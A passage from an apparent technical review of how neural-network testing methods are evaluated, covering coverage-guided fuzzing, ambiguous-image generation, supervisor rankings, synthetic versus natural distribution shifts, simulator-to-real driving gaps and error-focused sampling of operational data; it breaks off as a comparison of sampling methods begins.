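Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, say their results clearly refute Li's conclusion. They measure coverage of input properties rather than neurons. They describe each MNIST image by its digit, whether that digit normally has a closed loop, how bright the image is, and which of 25 regions its autoencoder encoding falls into. They look for pairs of values, such as a 7 in a certain region, that appear in one set of images but not in another.

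They trained a network on upright digits, where it was 99% accurate, and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. At 30 degrees, it correctly classified 76% of the digits whose pairs of values had all appeared in the upright data, but only 51% of those with an unseen pair. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%. So even among digits rotated by the same amount, those with an unseen pair were harder for the network to classify.

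This is useful, but it doesn't refute Li and colleagues, who tested coverage of the network's internal structure. The rotated digits are also altered inputs, and the results provide little evidence about the mistakes a network makes on upright handwriting. Without the autoencoder's regions, which depend on rotation, the researchers found no correlation between coverage and error. Together with the diversity results, their experiment suggests that comparing inputs with each other or with the training data is more promising than measuring neuron coverage.

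### Coverage-guided generation in 2026

Developers still use coverage to guide fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly alters inputs and prefers changes that raise coverage. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested whether this guidance helps a network that finds people in photographs of crowds. They retrained the network on thousands of altered images on which it had done much worse. In some runs, they kept an image only if it also raised coverage. Retraining made the network more robust, but they found no evidence that the coverage requirement helped.

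*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven coverage measures and three ways of choosing seeds on four image datasets, 84 configurations in all. The measures differed far more in running time than in results. Fuzzing took an average of about two hours with the fastest measure and more than two days with *k*-multisection coverage. Retraining on the generated failures raised accuracy on other generated images by an average of 78 percentage points, with only modest differences between the measures.

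Those accuracy gains were measured on images made by the same fuzzer, with effects such as fog, rain and blur. On the original test sets, average accuracy fell by 0.4 points. So small a fall is good news for developers who expect such conditions, but the retraining did not reduce the model's ordinary errors.

Researchers still disagree about what a coverage measure should do. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) criticises a newer measure, NLC, because adding tests can lower its score and because the score depends on the order of the tests, neither of which can happen with ordinary code coverage. The paper also questions how NLC's developers decided which test sets were better when they validated the measure.

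### Images that really could be either digit

Researchers had mostly tested supervisors on only a few kinds of troublesome input. Weiss and colleagues wanted to add truly ambiguous images, which are too rare in MNIST for testing, so they built a generator called AmbiGuess to make them.

AmbiGuess uses autoencoders, the family of networks that includes VAEs. In an ordinary autoencoder trained on all ten digits, the path from the code of a 0 to the code of a 7 can run through the 4s, so the images along it may be clear 4s. AmbiGuess therefore trains separate autoencoders for each pair of digits. During training, a second network, the discriminator, pushes the codes of the two digits into separate clusters with a nearly empty gap between them. Codes from the gap produce images that combine features of both digits. To add variety, AmbiGuess samples more often where a small change in the code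 changes the image a lot.

The discriminator also estimates how likely each code is to belong to each of the two digits. An image enters the test set only if the two probabilities differ by no more than 25 percentage points, as with 60% and 40%. AmbiGuess doesn't use the classifier under test or any supervisor to select images. The images in an earlier set of ambiguous digits were selected with a supervision method, which could bias results for or against supervisors that work similarly.

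To check the images, the researchers trained classifiers on ordinary and ambiguous digits together. On the ambiguous test images, the more probable digit was the classifiers' first choice 53% of the time and among their top two choices 98% of the time. Their top two choices were the two intended digits for 95% of the images. Ambiguous images should produce such results, but these classifiers had already learned from AmbiGuess's output. Classifiers trained only on ordinary digits picked the intended pair for 32% of the images. The researchers plausibly attribute such low scores to unfamiliarity, but judgements from independent people would settle the question. The researchers reviewed 300 images per dataset themselves and found only a few bad ones among the digits.

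A second set is based on Fashion-MNIST, where ambiguous images are often unrealistic. One image blends a shoe and a bag. It could confuse a person but is unlikely to appear in a shop's catalogue.

### Supervisors that swap places

Weiss and colleagues then gave 16 supervisors four kinds of troublesome input:

- ambiguous images from AmbiGuess
- adversarial images from four attacks
- corrupted images from existing collections
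- invalid images, meaning clothes shown to a digit classifier and digits shown to a clothing classifier

They scored each supervisor by its AUC-ROC, the chance that it gives a random troublesome image a higher alarm score than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a score below that means the supervisor tends to give ordinary images higher alarm scores. They averaged the results over four network designs, each trained five times. Each cell below gives the MNIST score, then the Fashion-MNIST score.

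| Supervisor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.97, 0.92 | 0.79, 0.61 | 0.78, 0.72 | 0.79, 0.74 |
| Dissector | 0.95, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.68 | 0.76, 0.72 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| DSA | 0.48, 0.31 | 0.93, 0.85 | 0.87, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.90 |
| MDSA | 0.31, 0.32 | 0.94, 0.86 | 0.87, 0.83 | 0.98, 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62, 0.53 | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.84, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.49 |

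Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its confidence over the classes. The classifier splits its confidence on an image that could be a 3 or an 8, so entropy detects such an image easily. Dissector trains a small classifier on each layer of the network and checks whether these classifiers support the network's final answer. DSA and MDSA measure surprise, the quantity used in surprise coverage, and flag an input when the network's activity is unlike its activity in training. The autoencoder flags images that it reconstructs poorly, as in SelfOracle.

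These last three therefore look for unfamiliar images. The researchers had put ambiguous images in the training data so that ambiguous test images would not also be unfamiliar. This makes the contrast between the supervisors very clear, but it probably exaggerates how badly DSA and MDSA would handle ambiguous digits in practice, because an ordinary training set contains few of them and they might look at least somewhat unfamiliar.

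A researcher's choice of failures can determine which supervisor ranks higher. On MNIST, MDSA scores 0.94 on adversarial images and 0.31 on ambiguous ones, while entropy scores 0.79 and 0.97. A supervisor's score on a mixture of the two is the weighted average of its separate scores, so MDSA ranks higher if ambiguous images make up less than about 19% of the mixture, and entropy ranks higher if they make up more.

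Results also vary within each kind of failure. The autoencoder detects clothes among digits almost perfectly but detects digits among clothes no better than chance, probably because a model that can rebuild detailed pictures can also rebuild simple ones. The adversarial scores depend on the strength of the attack. A weak attack barely changes the classifier's answer and leaves it unsure, which entropy can detect. A stronger attack could make the classifier nearly certain of the wrong answer, and entropy would then miss the error.

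None of the four kinds of input consists of natural errors. The digit classifiers were 97% accurate on ordinary images, so they misclassified about 3% of the images that the supervisors were supposed to leave alone, and an alarm on one of those counted against the supervisor. The scoring also called for an alarm on every corrupted image, even if the classifier read it correctly. The study shows that no single supervisor is best for every kind of input, and the researchers recommend combining several. It doesn't show which one would catch the largest number of natural errors.

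### Reporting results when natural errors are scarce

An evaluator with 20 natural errors should still report the result on those 20 separately, with the count and the uncertainty. For instance, a supervisor that catches all 11 naturally misread fives from the explanation study could miss up to 24% of such errors in the long run (with 95% confidence).

Two tools should be tested on the same errors, because only errors that one tool catches and the other misses can distinguish them. The supervisors in the earlier example caught 15 and 12 of 20 errors. That difference could come from five errors that only the first caught and two that only the second caught, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance 45% of the time. Six disagreements that all favour the same tool would happen by chance only 3% of the time, so even a small set of natural errors can sometimes reveal a large difference.

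An evaluator should report each kind of generated failure in a separate row, along with how the failures were made and how many of them people judged valid and correctly labelled. An overall average makes sense only if the evaluator knows roughly how common each kind is in use. Otherwise, the evaluator should report the mixture at which the ranking changes, such as the 19% above, so that developers can compare it with their own data. If the same tool leads on every kind and does at least as well as the others on the natural errors, a tentative ranking is reasonable. If the order changes from one kind to another, the evaluator should name the best tool for each kind rather than an overall winner.

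For tools that choose or score test sets, the report should give the number of errors, the estimated number of causes, and the evaluator's method for grouping the errors. It should also include a baseline of randomly chosen test sets of the same size.

Less accurate networks can supply more natural errors, as in the study of geometric diversity, but testing the tools on one such network isn't enough. An evaluator could train versions of the same network to 88%, 95% and 99% accuracy and compare the tools on the natural errors of each. If the tools rank the same on all three, that ranking is more likely to hold at 99.8%, where too few errors remain to check it.

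## Whether artificial image failures predict failures on real images

Developers often hope that a model robust to added blur, noise and digital rain will also perform better on unfamiliar real photographs. If so, artificial failures, which are easy to produce, can help them choose between models. The largest test of this idea used ImageNet classifiers, and smaller experiments have compared driving in simulation with driving a physical car.

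### Synthetic and natural shifts

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues call a shift synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness, and natural if the images are unmodified. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions. The synthetic conditions included 38 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, as well as adversarial attacks. The seven natural shifts used new photographs and video frames.

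Most of the classifiers fell into three groups: 78 had ordinary ImageNet training, 86 used a method meant to increase robustness, such as training on corrupted or adversarial images, and 30 were trained on much more data. Many of the robustness methods helped against synthetic changes but brought little or no consistent gain on natural ones. Extra training data helped slightly on several natural shifts, but one model trained on 300 million images showed no gain on new photographs.

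### Separating robustness from accuracy

A more accurate model usually does better on any test set, so a higher score on shifted data doesn't prove that a model is more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. β(*x*) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with original accuracy *x*. To estimate it, the researchers convert each accuracy *a* to ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which gives more weight to gains near 100%, and fit a straight line through the ordinary models.

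Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the original set usually score 70% on the shifted one, and those that score 90% usually score 82%. Model A scores 80% on the original set and 75% on the shifted one, which is 5 points above the usual score, so its effective robustness is +5 points. Model B scores 90% and 76%, so its effective robustness is −6 points. B is still the better choice for shifted images, because 76% is more than 75%, but its advantage comes from its higher general accuracy.

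A training method can give a model positive effective robustness and still lower its accuracy on the shifted set. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on the original test set and from 70% to 62% on the shifted set. If ordinary models that score 70% on the original set usually score 58% on the shifted set, the new model's effective robustness is +4 points, even though its accuracy on the shifted set fell by 8 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in shifted-set accuracy relative robustness. On video frames that differed only slightly from each other, they found that adversarially trained variants of ResNet-50, a common classifier, had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points and a relative robustness of −8.5.

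The researchers then checked whether models that were highly robust to synthetic changes also had high effective robustness on natural images. The table gives the correlations for models that had robustness measures or extra data.

| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 0.24 | −0.05 |
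| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust (YouTube frames) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation may be low partly because robustness on ImageNetV2 varied little. The largest gain among the more accurate models was about two points. The result concerns models from 2020 or earlier. It is strong evidence that the robustness measures of that time did not carry over to new photographs, but weaker evidence that no synthetic test could predict natural performance.

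### New samples and selected mistakes

ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A both consist of real photographs, but they serve different purposes. ImageNetV2 is a new test set built by repeating the original ImageNet collection procedure. Every ordinary model did worse on it than on the original, although people do about equally well on both. A model's original accuracy predicted its new accuracy almost perfectly (*r*² = 1.00 after rounding), so the ranking of classifiers barely changed, as with the recovered MNIST digits.

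EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained with 300 million extra images and one of the best models in 2020, lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2. An ordinary model with the same original accuracy would have lost 8.6, so EfficientNet-L2's effective robustness was only 1.1 points. Nobody selected the ImageNetV2 photographs to be difficult for a particular model, so the error rate on them is a fair estimate for photographs collected in the same way. It may be wrong for photographs taken in a factory or with a phone.

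ImageNet-A contains only labelled photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Its 7,500 natural failures far outnumber the 20 or so test images that an accurate MNIST classifier gets wrong. Some of the labels are wrong, but the images otherwise raise few doubts about validity or realism.

But these images can't be used to measure how often ResNet-50 fails, because they were selected so that it gets every one wrong. Suppose the collectors start with 10,000 photographs and keep only those a model misclassifies. A model that misclassifies 1,000 and a model that misclassifies ten would each score 0% on their own sets, although the first fails a hundred times as often. Calculating either failure rate would require counting the discarded photographs too.

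The ImageNet-A score of a model other than ResNet-50 measures how many of ResNet-50's mistakes that model still makes. It leaves out mistakes that only the new model makes, so it isn't a failure rate either. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra point on ordinary ImageNet photographs came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A.

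Selection explains this steep rise. If ResNet-50 misclassifies 10% of ordinary photographs, only those enter the selected set. A new model that corrects a tenth of them without making new mistakes gains one percentage point on ordinary photographs but ten on the selected set. Scores also rose sharply on Swag, a set of text questions chosen to be hard for existing language models. The best model scored 59% when Swag came out, and a new model, BERT, reached 86% two months later.

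ImageNet-A is much easier for recent models. Volkov and colleagues tested two strong classifiers on it in 2026, and when both agreed on an image, their answer matched the given label 85% of the time. A developer who wants natural images that a current model misclassifies would therefore have to repeat the selection with that model.

### Where artificial changes do predict natural errors

The higher correlations in the table are for video frames. YouTube compresses its videos, and frames from moving cameras are often blurred, so corruptions such as JPEG compression and blur may resemble real defects in these frames. Training results fit this explanation. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images gained 6.3 points on the YouTube frames, and one trained on images with random noise gained 4.0. Taori and colleagues don't explain these gains, and the same training didn't help consistently on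 the other natural sets.

Even if robustness to a corruption correlates with performance on real images, training on that corruption may not improve performance on them. Robustness to Gaussian blur and to brightness changes was among the better predictors of performance on new photographs, yet models trained on those two corruptions had no substantial effective robustness on those photographs. Some other property of the models might improve both scores.

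The clearest exception is ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A model trained with two methods that distort or mix images had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on this dataset. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7, and its accuracy on the renditions was 5.7 points higher than that of the model it came from. A plausible reason is that these methods make a classifier rely less on fine texture, which a painting changes without changing the object's shape.

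There is also a geometric argument that adversarial robustness should bring robustness to noise. A classifier divides the space of possible images into labelled regions. An attack moves an image straight towards the nearest boundary, at distance *d*. Random noise spreads over all *D* pixel values, so only about 1/√*D* of its length points in any one direction. Colour images of 224 by 224 pixels have 150,528 values, so noise must be roughly 390 times as long as the attack to have a similar effect. This fits the observation in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) that networks usually withstand strong random noise although a tiny crafted change can fool them. If training doubles *d*, it also roughly doubles the noise the model tolerates.

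The argument requires a nearly flat boundary and noise that affects all pixels independently and equally. Fog and lighting changes alter many pixels together, so they move the image in particular directions. The boundary may be much closer or farther in those directions than in the direction of the attack.

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, show that even for simple data, an input's distance from the nearest adversarial input can be a poor guide to how often chance errors change its label. Suppose a classifier uses two measurements. One input would change its label if the first measurement rose by 1 unit, and errors in that measurement have a standard deviation of 0.5. Another input would change its label if the second measurement rose by 2 units, and errors in that measurement have a standard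 deviation of 4. The first input is closer to an adversarial input, but a chance error changes its label only 2% of the time, compared with 31% for the second.

One proposal is to draw many realistic errors at random and count how often the prediction changes. This requires a good model of the errors and works only for inputs with few measurements. For photographs, a developer can at least record the blur, noise and compression of the actual camera and test with corruptions of the same kind and strength.

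### Simulator images and camera images

A driving model trained on camera images may steer badly in a simulator because the simulated road looks different from a real one. It might handle the same road well in reality. The rendering would then have caused the failure, and a developer who tried to repair the model would be fixing a problem that does not occur in real driving.

How much a steering model's error differs between simulated and real images depends on the model. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) matched 92 simulated drives to stretches of dashboard video with similar steering, then compared the errors of three public steering models on each pair. For Autumn and Komanda, the average errors on simulated and real images were within 2.5 degrees of each other in over 95% of the pairs. For Chauffeur, only 66%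 of the pairs were that close, and in all the others the error was larger on the simulated images.

The researchers conclude that simulator images are a reliable substitute for real ones, but the 2.5-degree limit is generous. Autumn's average error on the real video was only about 0.85 degrees. Its results on simulated and real images differed by an average of 0.7 degrees, which is small enough for a rough test but nearly as large as the error the test is supposed to measure.

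Image translators try to remove the difference. They keep the content of a simulator image, such as the shape of the road, and change its appearance to match the training images. Amini and Nejati (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, compared three of them:

- CycleGAN trains two GANs, one to turn simulator images into realistic ones and another to turn them back. It doesn't need matching pairs of images.
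- Neural style transfer takes one real image as a model for colours and textures and gradually adjusts the simulator image until its style matches.
- SAEVAE, the researchers' own translator, first trains a VAE on the realistic images and then freezes it. It trains a second autoencoder to change simulator images so that the frozen VAE can reconstruct them well.

For a simulator image *x*, SAEVAE's second autoencoder *S* minimises

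‖*S*(*x*) − *x*‖₁ + α‖*V*(*S*(*x*)) − *S*(*x*)‖₁

where *V* is the frozen VAE and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. The first term keeps the translated image close to the original. The second is small if the translated image resembles the VAE's training data, which is the principle behind filters such as SelfOracle. The number α sets the balance between the two.

Amini and Nejati trained four steering models and measured their average errors on unused images from the training dataset, on simulator images, and on translated simulator images. The last column gives the share of the difference between 0.522 and 0.245 that each translator removed.

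| Test images | Average steering error | Gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| From the training dataset | 0.245 | |
| Simulator, untranslated | 0.522 | |
| Simulator, translated by SAEVAE | 0.364 | 57% |
| Simulator, translated by CycleGAN | 0.469 | 19% |
| Simulator, with neural style transfer | 0.522 | 0% |

These results show that appearance alone can greatly change the measured error. They are weaker evidence about real cameras, because the training dataset, Udacity Jungle, isn't from the real world either. The researchers chose it because its images look fairly realistic and differ from those of their simulator, BeamNG.

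A second experiment tested a model that finds cars on real street photographs from the KITTI dataset. SAEVAE removed about 18% of the gap, but the model scored only 0.014 on the real photographs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Either the model barely worked or something was wrong with the scoring, so this experiment adds little evidence.

The researchers also let the four steering models drive on 100 random simulated roads. With SAEVAE, cars left their lane an average of 1.4 times per road, down from 2.1. The largest reduction for any model was 40%. The paper's claim that translators reduce the frequency and severity of failures by up to 80% appears to come from a measure of distance from the edge of the lane. None of these roads had a physical counterpart, so the experiment can't show whether the failures that disappeared were false alarms or real weaknesses that the translator had hidden.

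### Did translated images still reveal faults?

Amini and Nejati checked whether translated tests could still reveal faults, because a translator that made every image easy would also reduce errors. They clustered each model's internal responses to the test images and used the number of clusters to estimate the number of faults. For the four steering models, the untranslated images formed 2, 2, 2 and 15 clusters, while the images translated by SAEVAE formed 83, 82, 104 and 50. They conclude that translation preserves or improves the tests' ability to reveal faults.

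That conclusion is doubtful. Amini and Nejati describe clustering the responses to all test inputs, but Aghababaeyan and colleagues, whose method they build on, counted clusters of errors. The earlier study found no link between faults and the broader kind of cluster. The rise from 2 clusters to 83 may only mean that the model responds to untranslated images in much the same way because they all look unfamiliar. A better test would be to plant known faults in a model and count how many each set of images reveals.

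Translation can also produce wrong labels. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, used a simulator to generate maps that label every pixel with a category such as road, car or building. A GAN then turned each map into a realistic image of a European street, with the map serving as the correct answer. Retraining on the resulting failures raised a model's accuracy by eight percentage points. But if the GAN paints a wall where the map has a car, a model that labels it a wall is marked wrong. The researchers added a measure to their search to separate relevant images from irrelevant ones.

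Developers also cannot rely on how realistic the images look. In a lecture on *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco (2026) reported that common scores for the realism of single images correlated only weakly with the behaviour of driving models, and several correlated in the wrong direction. Scores that focused on task-relevant objects did better.

### From one wrong prediction to a crash

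Single-image testing, also called offline testing, gives a model a fixed series of images and compares each output with the correct one. In closed-loop testing, also called online testing, the model steers a car, so each output changes where the car is and what its camera records next.

This is why a large error on one image may be harmless. At 30 km/h, a car that points 10 degrees off course for one twentieth of a second, the time between two video frames, moves about 7 cm sideways. The next images show its new position, and the model can steer back. An error of only 1 degree in the same direction on every image would move the car a metre sideways in about seven seconds if nothing corrected it. (This simplification treats a steering error as a fixed error in direction. A real car would follow a curve.)

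Ul Haq and colleagues tested their three steering models on single images and in driving, across 90 simulated scenarios. They counted an average error of 2.5 degrees or more as a single-image failure, and a deviation of roughly a metre from the centre of the lane as a driving failure. The table shows the total results for the three models.

| Average error on single images | Car stayed near the centre | Car went too far off centre |
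|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 degrees | 44 | 150 |
| 2.5 degrees or more | 2 | 74 |

The two tests disagreed in 152 of 270 cases (56%). In all but two of these, the model passed on single images but drove badly. In one scenario the error was below 1 degree on every image, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre. In the other two cases, the model failed on single images but drove well enough to pass. Both were close to the limits, and the researchers think the cars would have gone too far off centre on a longer road.

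The experiment is consistent with the point about isolated errors, because it averaged each model's errors over a whole drive. An average error of 2.5 degrees usually requires many wrong predictions. The models also drove poorly in this simulator, failing in 83% of all cases, so it isn't surprising that nearly every drive with a large average error failed.

Recoveries give more direct evidence. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) describes tests that disturbed a model car by digitally altering its camera images. In 45 of 285 simulated laps, the car's outputs took it off the track, but later outputs steered it back and it finished.

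### Repeating simulated tests on a physical car

The same study repeated the laps with a small physical car on an 11-metre indoor track. The simulator contained a copy of the track and the car. The study tested three network designs in both settings, with 19 kinds of image corruption at five strengths and with adversarial changes to the images. The table gives the number of laps the cars completed without leaving the track.

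| Change to the camera images | Laps in each setting | Completed in simulator | Completed by physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Digital weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast or saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower image quality | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| Adversarial changes | 36 | 4 | 14 |

Noise had a similar effect on the simulated and physical cars. Changes in brightness and colour did far more harm to the physical car, perhaps because its images already varied with the light in the room. Adversarial changes did less harm to the physical car than to the simulated one. The researchers suggest that natural variation and noise in camera images interfere with the attack, while a simulator's clean images are easier to exploit. A developer who relied on the simulator would therefore have overestimated the harm from adversarial changes to the physical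 car and underestimated the harm from lighting changes.

For the corruptions, 58% of the paired laps had the same outcome, meaning that both cars finished cleanly, both left the track and recovered, or both failed to recover. Because so many laps ended in failure, about 46% would have matched even if the outcomes for each design had been paired at random. The comparison also involves two different networks for each design, one trained on simulated images and one on real images, so some of the mismatches may come from training and not from the test setting.

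Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, removed that problem by testing the same two driving systems in every setting. One was a network trained on real camera images. The other located obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light, and used separate programs to plan a path and steer. They tested both in a simulator, on a small physical car, and in two hybrid settings. The first hybrid combined the physical car with simulated sensor data. The second, called mixed reality, added virtual objects to the physical car's own sensor data.

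The table shows how many runs ended with the car leaving the track or hitting an obstacle. On an easier course in the original room, no system failed in any setting.

| System and course | Simulator | Physical car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Fully physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
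| Lidar system, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar system, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The hybrids help locate the cause. On the difficult course, the camera network kept failing when the researchers replaced the simulated car with a physical one, but stopped failing when they replaced the simulated images with mostly real ones. The failures therefore came from the simulated images rather than the simulated car's motion. For the lidar system, the researchers bypassed the sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs in both the simulator and reality, so its failures in reality came from faulty detection that the simulator did not reproduce.

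Stocco summarised these results in a lecture, saying that networks that steer directly from images look worse in simulation, while systems with separate parts look better. The first half of that summary doesn't hold in the new room, where the camera network passed every simulated run and failed every physical one. The study covered two systems and three courses, so it shows that both simulated failures and simulated successes can be false, but not how common either is. Mixed reality matched the physical failure counts in every test, but it still needs a car and a track.

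Some researchers run the same test in several simulators and trust the failures on which the simulators agree. This can remove failures caused by a quirk of one simulator. It doesn't protect against a simplification that the simulators share, such as noise-free lidar, and it can't reveal failures that all of them miss.

For full-size vehicles, practitioners interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) named reflections, shadows, materials and sensor behaviour as hard to simulate. They also said that how realistic a simulator must be depends on the purpose of the test. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a simulator benchmark, pairs each unusual route with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic, so a drop in performance must come from the unusual element. Its developers use it to compare driving systems and don't claim that the results carry over directly to real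 roads.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. About three quarters tried to reduce these differences, but only 61 measured more than one of sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how realistic the images are can't show whether better images make the test results more accurate. To find that out, developers have to repeat simulated tests on a physical vehicle. They should include some tests that the system passed in simulation, because repeating only the failed tests wouldn't reveal failures that the simulator missed.

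## Looking for errors in real operational data

A developer whose model is already in use can find natural errors without a generator. If the model is 99.8% accurate and has processed a million inputs, about 2,000 of its outputs were wrong, and these errors are realistic because they occurred in use. They are hard to find because the inputs arrive without labels, and a person labelling inputs at random would have to label about 500 for each error found. The developer can instead label the inputs that seem most likely to have produced errors, then correct the estimated error rate for the uneven selection. Estimating a system's failure rate from the inputs it receives in use is called operational testing.

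### How DeepEST chooses what to label

DeepEST, the method that Guerriero and colleagues proposed in 2021, relies on a signal that an output may be wrong. The signal can be the classifier's confidence or one of two surprise measures, which are higher for inputs unlike the training data. A fourth variant multiplies the confidence by one minus the surprise (scaled from 0 to 1) and treats the result as the chance that the output is right.

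The program picks the first input at random, and a person labels it. It then picks each further input to be labelled by a weighted choice with 80% probability and at random with 20% probability. Once the sample contains an input with a strong clue to an error, such as a confidence below 0.7, the weighted choice favours other inputs in proportion to the strength of their clues. This helps if errors come in clusters. The random choices get the search out of unproductive clusters and give every input some chance of selection.

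The program knows that chance exactly. With *N* inputs in the pool and *m* already labelled, input *i* has the probability

*q*ᵢ = 0.8 × *w*ᵢ/*W* + 0.2 × 1/(*N* − *m*)

where *w*ᵢ is the input's weight and *W* is the total weight of all unlabelled inputs. After each label, the program estimates the total number of errors in the pool as

errors found so far + *y*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if the new output is wrong and 0 if it is right. This is correct on average. Each remaining error has probability *q*ᵢ of being drawn and adds 1/*q*ᵢ when it is, so it contributes exactly one to the expected total. DeepEST averages the estimates from all the steps and divides by *N* to get the error rate.

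### Five classifiers, 200 labels each

Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five classifiers. The pools were ordinary test sets of 10,000 images with the labels hidden, so the true error counts were known. The table gives the average number of errors found with 200 labels over 30 repetitions. The last two columns, calculated from the published ratios, give the mean squared error of the accuracy estimates relative to that of simple random sampling, so a value above 1 is worse.

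| Network and dataset | Errors in pool | Found at random | Found by confidence | Found by combined clue | Squared error, confidence | Squared error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, MNIST | 95 | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 132 | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 641 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 | 1,934 | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
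| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 2,952 | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The paper's main claim is that DeepEST finds 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods. This holds for the confidence variant on the three most accurate classifiers, but on the other two that variant found only two to three times as many. A factor of five was impossible on CIFAR-100, where random sampling already found 57 errors in 200 labelled inputs.

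The variant that found the most errors gave worse accuracy estimates than random sampling on all five classifiers. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, its 200 labels estimated accuracy about as well as 28 random ones would. The variant using the combined clue gave better estimates than random sampling on three classifiers, including both accurate digit classifiers, but found far fewer errors than the variant using confidence. With only 30 repetitions, differences of less than a factor of two could be due to chance.

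Random sampling can miss an accurate model's errors entirely. In one set of small samples from the CN5 pool, 18 of the 30 repetitions contained no errors, which gave an estimated accuracy of 100%.

### Why one error can add 95

A simplified version of the method shows where the imprecision comes from. Suppose a pool of 10,000 inputs contains 100 errors, and a clue flags 500 inputs, including 80 of the errors. The remaining 20 errors are among the 9,500 unflagged inputs.

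A developer labels 100 flagged inputs and 100 others, choosing at random within each group. On average, the flagged inputs yield 16 errors and the others 0.21, whereas 200 labels spread over the whole pool would yield two. Each labelled flagged input represents five inputs and each of the other labelled inputs represents 95, so an error adds 5 or 95 to the estimated total, depending on its group. The expected estimate is 16 × 5 + 0.21 × 95, or 100, which matches the true number of errors in the pool.

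But no single sample is likely to give an estimate of 100. In 81% of samples, the developer finds no errors among the other inputs and estimates about 80. In 17%, the developer finds one error and estimates about 175. In the remaining 2%, the estimate is about 270 or higher. The estimate is unbiased because a few large overestimates balance many modest underestimates.

How the developer divides the labels determines how bad this gets.

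| Labels on flagged and other inputs | Errors found | Added by a flagged error | Added by another error | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random from the whole pool | 2 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| 59 and 141 | 10 | 8 | 67 | 43 |
| 100 and 100 | 16 | 5 | 95 | 46 |
| 190 and 10 | 30 | 3 | 950 | 138 |

The second row shows Neyman allocation, which gives the most precise estimate. It assigns labels to each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of the outcome within it. An even split finds more errors and is nearly as precise. Putting almost every label on flagged inputs finds 30 errors, but the estimate is much worse than one from random labels.

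The other inputs contribute 87% of the variance in the even split, although they hold only a fifth of the errors. They also make the estimate sensitive to labelling mistakes. If the labeller marks one of their correct outputs as an error, the estimate rises by 95.

The errors found this way are natural but not representative. In the example, a fifth of the pool's errors are unflagged, compared with only about one in 77 of the errors found. If the clue is low confidence, a developer who groups the found errors by cause will see many digits the model was unsure about and hardly any confident mistakes. Low confidence also selects ambiguous inputs, whose labels are open to dispute.

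### Which sampling method to use

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compared eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers and two steering models. They trained the classifiers on part of the data and kept the rest as a pool of unseen inputs, which for MNIST held 60,500 digits. These are the average numbers of errors found with 200 labels on MNIST, using confidence as the clue:

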